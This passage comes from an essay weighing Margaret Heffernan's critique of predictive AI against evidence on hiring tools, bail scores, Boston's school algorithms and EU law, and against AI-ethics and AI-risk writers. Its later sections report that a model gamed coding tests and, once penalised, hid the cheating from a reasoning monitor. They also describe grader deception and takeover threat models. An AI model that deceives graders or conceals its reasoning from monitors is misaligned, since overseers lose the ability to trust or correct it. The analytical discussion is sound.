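Breast screening is a better example of people and software working together. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, software rated the scans and marked suspicious areas, and radiologists made the decision. They detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists working without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent rarer, though that could be chance. Interim results showed a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading work. The trial didn't test how well the radiologists read scans without the software afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they would lose skill, as the Polish doctors may have.

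### Amazon's hiring tool

Software that learns from past decisions can learn their faults. In her 2019 essay for the consultancy Jericho Chambers, Heffernan said Amazon had shown that hiring software was "ineradicably biased", because it learned from a mostly male workforce, selected men and rejected women. She wrote that even Amazon gave up after two years of trying to fix it.

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the original report, supports much of this. Amazon's engineers trained the tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers removed those penalties but couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

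But bias was only part of the reason Amazon stopped. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its rankings but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Nobody showed that a particular woman had missed out on a job because of the tool. Abandoning it didn't prove that bias can't be removed, and Amazon soon set up a new team to try again with a focus on diversity. The engineers could also see which words the tool penalised, whereas a recruiter with the same prejudice leaves no such record.

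### Where does analysis become moral judgment?

Heffernan's better reply to the studies of accuracy is that they don't test whether the software is predicting the right thing. In the same essay she wrote that AI "oversteps a fundamental boundary between objective analysis and moral judgment". Software might forecast rearrest very well, but rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, because many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. New York's bail judges were at least supposed to consider only risk, but a judge passing sentence also has to consider what the offender deserves.

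Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of committing a crime if released. Jailing them all prevents about 20 people from offending and locks up about 80 who would not have offended. Even if the 20 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't settle whether jailing them all is justified. Somebody has to choose how much risk justifies jail, a choice Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call normative rather than empirical.

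Fairness requires a similar choice. In the invented example below, software flags people with a 60 per cent risk of reoffending and does not flag people with a 20 per cent risk. Group A contains more high-risk people than group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| People the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
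| People who never reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, people the software wrongly flags | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

In both groups, 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend, so a flag means the same thing in each. Yet a person who would never reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The software also misses a larger share of reoffenders in group B than in group A. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot, except in very unusual cases, keep the meaning of a flag the same in both groups and also produce equal rates of wrongful flags and of missed reoffenders. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

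Heffernan's wording is slightly inaccurate because it implies that the software oversteps. People make the moral choice when they set its target and threshold, and the danger is that they present that choice as a technical matter.

Her other example, from Boston, shows this better than she realised. She wrote that an attempt to allocate school places more fairly "backfired completely" because the programmers knew nothing about how poor families live, including the timetables of parents with three jobs. From 2014, Boston used an algorithm that gave each family a list of schools to choose from, based on their home address. *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools’ Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018) found that the algorithm shortened journeys, slightly reduced racial integration and left existing inequalities in place. The city had too few good schools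 in its mostly Black neighbourhoods, which no method of allocating places could change.

The public failure she describes came from a different project, which set school start times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* that districts stagger these times so that one bus can serve several schools. In 2017 the three MIT researchers produced a timetable for Boston that would have let more teenagers sleep later, got young children home before dark and saved money. The law professor Ellen Goodman tells the story in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Under the old timetable, 39 per cent of white pupils started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time, as did smaller shares of other groups. Under the new one, about 54 per cent of every major racial group would have started then.

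But the plan changed start times at 84 per cent of schools, and some young children would have gone from a 9:30 start to a 7:15 one. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it. The superintendent dropped the plan within weeks. In a statement carried by WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he conceded that it would have disrupted families more than he intended.

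The timetable never came into force, so it could not have produced the worse results that Heffernan describes. The consultation had reached about 10,000 people, so the designers had not ignored families either. Heffernan is right, however, about the burden on poor families. Civil rights groups, including the NAACP, opposed the plan because poorer households could less easily rearrange their days. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, had signed an article criticising the city, but changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families were white.

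The algorithm could have produced a timetable with fewer changes if the district had asked for one. Goodman points out that fewer changes would have meant less equality, which is a choice for a city to make in public. The consultation had never shown families how the plan would affect their own mornings, and Goodman and Ito both think that letting people try out the trade-offs would have helped. Heffernan makes a very similar argument for citizens' assemblies.

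### Can anyone contest the result?

Boston's plan also gave unhappy families no way to appeal. Elsewhere, Heffernan blames trade secrecy for errors that nobody can trace.

Human decisions can be hard to trace too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment, a rule using only two factors best explained about three-quarters of the participants' decisions. A defendant may therefore hear reasons that had little to do with the outcome. But even if a judge's stated reasons weren't the real ones, a lawyer can question them and a higher court can overturn the decision.

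Secrecy also varies between systems. The company behind COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, publishes little about how it works, whereas anyone can look up the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment and add up the points. Hurley (2018) reported in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania owns its child-protection software and has made its workings public. Governments can insist on openness when they buy or build such systems.

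Courts have sometimes intervened in decisions based on algorithms. Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no way to check their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

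In February 2025, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the credit-rating firm had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a firm might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. EU countries may not pass a general rule that decides such cases in favour of secrecy in advance.

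So Heffernan's claim to Aubrey in 2021, that trade secrecy ends the argument, no longer holds in the EU. The ruling applies only to decisions that machines make without real human involvement and that seriously affect someone, although the same court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A separate law covers the police and criminal courts, so her parole example mostly falls outside the ruling. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in Britain, where she lives, or in America, where many of her examples come from.

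An explanation doesn't correct a mistake either. EU law generally also lets people ask for a human to review an automated decision. This helps only if the reviewer is able and willing to disagree with the decision, and someone who has never made such a decision alone may not be.

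## How does her position compare with AI ethics and AI risk?

Heffernan shares most of her worries with writers on AI ethics, who study the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and concentrated power. People who work on AI risk fear that very capable AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe.

| | Heffernan | AI ethics | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | People give up judgment and choice to systems that can't do what their sellers promise | Unfair, secret or manipulative systems, and the power they give their owners | AI that people can't control, or that leaves them without influence |
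| Who causes it? | Firms that sell certainty and managers who buy it | Companies and public bodies, and weak laws | Developers who build systems faster than they learn to control them |
| What counts as evidence? | Business cases, interviews, her own career | Audits, documented cases, tests of accuracy | Experiments on AI systems, theory, forecasts |
| What should be done? | Preparedness, small experiments, public deliberation | Audits, rights of appeal, bans on some uses | Safety research, tighter security, limits on development |

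### The writers she draws on

Heffernan told Aubrey that Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) was "a real masterpiece". Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard, begins in the early 2000s, when Google found that its search records held more information than it needed to improve the search engine. It used the surplus to predict which advertisements people would click, and other companies copied it. Zuboff argues that competition then pushed them all to make their predictions more certain, and that the most reliable way to do that is to influence the behaviour they are predicting.

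Her examples are better than Amazon's patent. The company behind Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt for creatures in real places, charged businesses such as McDonald's in Japan for bringing players to their premises. In 2012 Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether their moods would change to match. Their moods did, but the effect was only about one word in every thousand they wrote, so the experiment is better evidence of Facebook's willingness to steer people than of its ability to do so.

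Heffernan thinks companies steer people because prediction has failed. Zuboff thinks they do it because a prediction is worth more when it comes true, a reason that would hold however accurate forecasting became. Zuboff also proposes a legal remedy, a ban on markets in predictions of people's behaviour, while Heffernan mostly urges people to remember that they have a choice.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who once worked for a hedge fund, argues in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that the scoring systems to fear are those that are opaque, work on a large scale and do serious damage. In one of her cases, Washington DC dismissed a teacher, Sarah Wysocki, in 2011 because of a formula based partly on pupils' test results, although her head teacher and the parents thought well of her. Wysocki suspected that somebody had inflated her pupils' scores the year before, which would have made honest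 results look like a decline. Nobody proved it, but the formula couldn't take the possibility into account. O'Neil contrasts such systems with baseball statistics, which are public and which analysts can check against the next game. She doesn't object to prediction that people can inspect and correct, and she went on to found a firm that audits algorithms.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closest to Heffernan on whether predictive AI works, and they add the technical tests that her critique lacks. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, examines eight systems, including tools for bail, child protection and hiring, and finds that the same seven objections apply to each.

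One objection is that an accurate prediction can be a bad guide to action. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a model that researchers built to identify low-risk pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, and in the records they were, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Heffernan's complaint that nobody can know the future doesn't cover this kind of failure, because the model had correctly learned the pattern in past records.

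Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among applicants who meet a basic standard. With this proposal, they take unpredictability as seriously as Heffernan does. Unlike a citizens' assembly, a partial lottery could handle thousands of decisions a week.

### Véliz on prediction and power

In *Prophecy* (2026), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, makes the argument most like Heffernan's. She summarises it in Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, with a story about Louis XI of France. The king had decided to have his astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him when he would die. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so the king let him live. The answer controlled the king's behaviour even though it contained no knowledge of the future.

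In *Beware the AI Prophets*, a podcast from The Maybe, Véliz calls prediction "a command disguised as description". Even someone who says it will rain may be proposing to stay indoors. She grants that a weather forecast can be a good educated guess, and it doesn't change the weather. Forecasts about people are different because people act on them. Her Oxford college, Hertford, lists loans, jobs, flats and organ transplants among the things that now depend on such forecasts.

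Like Heffernan, Véliz prefers preparation to prediction. But she develops a theory of power that Heffernan only sketches, which leads her to a different view of accuracy. She points out that it is easy to predict where a man will be tomorrow if you put him in jail. She therefore sees better forecasts of human behaviour as a sign that somebody has gained control over it. Progress in AI forecasting weakens Heffernan's claim that prediction fails, but Véliz could take it as support for hers.

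Carissa Véliz goes too far in treating predictable behaviour as a mark of "manipulation and tyranny". The Danish model that predicted early deaths didn't cause them, and a free election can have an obvious winner. She also notes that Rome's obsession with divination coincided with the fall of the Republic, but Romans may have turned to diviners because the Republic was already failing. Her legal proposals don't depend on these claims. In *Privacy Is Power* (2020) she called for an end to personalised advertising and to the trade in personal data, which would deprive predictive systems of much of their data.

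### What Heffernan knows from running companies

Heffernan's advantage over these writers is that she understands the executives who buy AI. In Leading People's early 2025 podcast *How to Lead and Thrive in an Unpredictable World*, she describes senior executives who feel that they must "do AI" without knowing what it is or where it would add value. She also explains why a bad system can look like a success to them. A company that replaces its call centre with bots gets figures showing faster and cheaper service, but nobody measures how much its customers have come to hate it.

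Heffernan has also seen the technology's sellers first-hand. In *When Super-Chickens Started to Roost*, she recalls a 2014 meeting of start-up chief executives in California. An investor opened it by announcing that there was nothing wrong with healthcare that getting rid of doctors wouldn't fix, then went on to teachers and lawyers. This is one investor's speech, but it helps explain why she thinks that removing people is often the aim of the technology.

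Her business experience doesn't make her reliable on economics. In the podcast she cites a rough estimate by the economist Paul Krugman that AI will eventually add about 1 per cent to GDP, and asks who would invest billions "for a 1% return". But a share of GDP isn't a return on investment. One per cent of America's GDP is about $300 billion a year, and whether that is a good return depends on how much was invested to get it.

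### Systems too capable to control

Heffernan objects that AI can't do what its makers promise, whereas Paul Christiano fears that it will soon do far more. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later headed AI safety at a US government institute, and has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that neither an ordinary citizen nor the American president could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

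His argument, as reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), starts with how companies train AI. A model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. The developers want the model to help people, but they reward high scores, which a model can sometimes get by deceiving the grader.

Suppose a model can honestly solve half its tasks, and scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If it cheats, it scores 1 unless the grader catches it, in which case it scores 0. Cheating then gives a higher average score whenever the grader catches fewer than half of the cheats. If the developers also subtract a point for each cheat they catch, cheating gives a higher average only when the grader catches fewer than a quarter. Better graders therefore reduce the incentive to cheat, but a more capable model may be harder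 to catch, and its developers will probably set it harder tasks, which it can honestly solve less often.

Researchers have observed this on a small scale. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that learned to pass coding tests by making the program quit before the tests had run. A second model detected the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

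The further step in the argument for takeover risk is that a sufficiently capable system could protect its score, or any other goal, by taking power from the people who can mark it down or switch it off. Cheating on a coding test shows that training can reward the wrong thing, but not that a system will make long-term plans against its makers. Christiano still thinks the danger is close. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms "right now".

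He gave more detail in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Without a slowdown, he sees a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could overthrow the government will exist within a year. His estimate for an actual takeover is lower, because a system able to seize power might not do so. He thinks better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. He wants laboratories to pause until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise a laboratory that wanted to stop would have to worry about a thief continuing its work.

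One of Heffernan's complaints about management is close to this, although she doesn't connect the two. She told Leading People that employees put so much effort into hitting their targets, or working around them, that they have little left for thinking. Her MBA students ask how many words an essay needs and whether to indent the paragraphs, and she refuses to tell them because she wants their own idea of excellence. The students too have learned to satisfy the grader, although she can still fail them.

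### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an AI risk much closer to Heffernan's in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and states have less reason to keep people content, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and often listen to them less.

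Losses in one part of society then spread to others. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its wealth to influence laws, and a government that no longer needs many taxpayers has less reason to resist. Nobody has to plan this, because each firm replaces staff for ordinary reasons, and a firm that refuses may lose business to its rivals.

Heffernan fears a similar gradual loss of influence. In its summary of *Uncharted*, the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes people who hand too much to machines as "narcotized recipients of the future". In her account, this happens because people let their abilities decay, so practice could in principle protect them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which people could keep all their skills and still lose influence, because nobody needs to employ them.

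Heffernan sees an economic limit to automation because, she says in the podcast, people without an income aren't going to be customers. This limit is weaker than it sounds, since companies can also sell to governments, to one another and to the people who own the machines. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have, for instance through labour's share of income, and requiring human decisions in important roles. Their case is mostly theoretical, and voters might well react before they lost their influence. But it explains how sensible choices by individual managers could add up to a result that none of them wanted and that advice to individual managers can't fix.

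### Heffernan on superintelligence

Heffernan appears to have published nothing on superintelligence or on AI causing human extinction. Her own list, *Articles & Interviews*, runs to January 2026 and has no title about either.

Heffernan comes closest to the subject of AI risk at the end of *USE IT OR LOSE IT*, where she recommends Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* on the "dangers and promises" of AI. Russell co-wrote the leading textbook on AI, and *Human Compatible* is mainly about how to keep superintelligent machines under control. He published an adapted chapter as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Heffernan's recommendation doesn't show that she accepts the book's thesis, though, and she cites Russell only on what calculators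 did to mental arithmetic.

Elsewhere, the dangers she discusses are social. In her article on AI and artists, Heffernan (2025) says that opponents of AI expect "brutal inequality" between its masters and its slaves, and that such a polarised debate repels reasonable people. When she asked in the podcast whether everyone could "just slow down", she was talking about debt and unemployment. In her February 2025 essay, she lists how long life on Earth will continue among other uncertainties, such as business growth and the pandemic, but doesn't connect it to AI. These passages don't show whether she would accept Christiano's warning.

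### Véliz's answer to the forecasts of extinction

Véliz has taken a side. Newport (2026) recounts in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that on 9 September 2026 several employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport objected on technical grounds that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be enough. That is also a confident forecast, and human and AI forecasters have lately tended to underestimate AI.

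Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, looks instead at the people making the predictions. She says anyone who hears of a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030 should ask who is speaking, who gains if others believe it, and what data the number comes from. She suspects executives of frightening the public into giving them more power, in return for a promise to control what they are creating. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes a similar charge. Véliz adds that algorithms aren't moral agents, so we should ask how dangerous the people and companies behind them are. She wants to build a different kind of AI, not slow it down.

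An AI-risk researcher could answer that a speaker's motives don't settle whether a warning is true, and that Christiano's warning is hard to read as a sales pitch, since he wants laboratories to stop some of their most valuable work. A system can also be dangerous without being a moral agent, as a virus is. If people are as bad at predicting technology as Véliz says, that is a reason to doubt reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones.

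Her question about data is harder to answer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent, but Fortune reports that he called this a "wild guess". Nobody can check such an estimate against past takeovers in the way they can check a superforecaster's predictions against election results.

Believing a warning could also change the outcome. Fear may lead governments to insist on precautions that make the forecast false, or it may lead companies to race to build a superintelligence before somebody less careful does, which would make the forecast more likely to come true.

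Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from surveillance and disinformation, as Noema argued in 2023. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on 10,800 people in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The result may not hold for legislators, who have limited time.

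### Would preparedness cover an AI catastrophe?

Heffernan's distrust of confident forecasts applies as much to Christiano's forecast of three years as to any executive's date for an age of abundance. In *Uncharted*, she wrote that people who claim to know the future are "simply trying to own it". But her case for preparedness starts from disasters such as epidemics, which are certain to happen, but at times nobody can predict. It seems to follow that she should favour some precautions against an AI catastrophe without believing anybody's date for one, though she hasn't drawn that conclusion herself.

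Hinton reasons the same way. Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him comparing the future of AI to fog, because we can see a year or two ahead and nothing beyond that. He concludes that people should be doing a huge amount of work now to contain the risks.

The analogy with epidemics is imperfect. Heffernan can call another epidemic certain because there have been so many, whereas no AI has ever taken over. Applying her principle to AI therefore requires at least a rough judgment that the chance isn't negligible, and that judgment must be more precise when the precaution costs more. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a precaution would halve its probability. If the probability is 1 per cent, the precaution saves 5 units on average (0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000). If it is 10 per cent, the saving is 50. Protecting models from theft might cost 2 units, which would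 be worth it at either probability. A long pause in development might cost 40, which would be worth it only at 10 per cent. People who refuse to put any price on extinction will reject this calculation. Anyone who accepts it can support cheap precautions without trusting the forecasters, but needs a forecast to judge the expensive ones.

Heffernan already wants some of the inexpensive precautions against AI risk, for other reasons. A hospital whose staff can still work with the software switched off is better protected against a power cut, a faulty update and a hostile AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this sort of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although they doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to fear.

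Her other advice applies less well to AI risk. CEPI's vaccines are useful after an outbreak has begun, but after a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, nobody would be able to use what they had prepared. Small experiments have the same limit, because they depend on people being able to recover from failure. When Jos de Blok's ideas failed in the fire service, he could go back to nursing.
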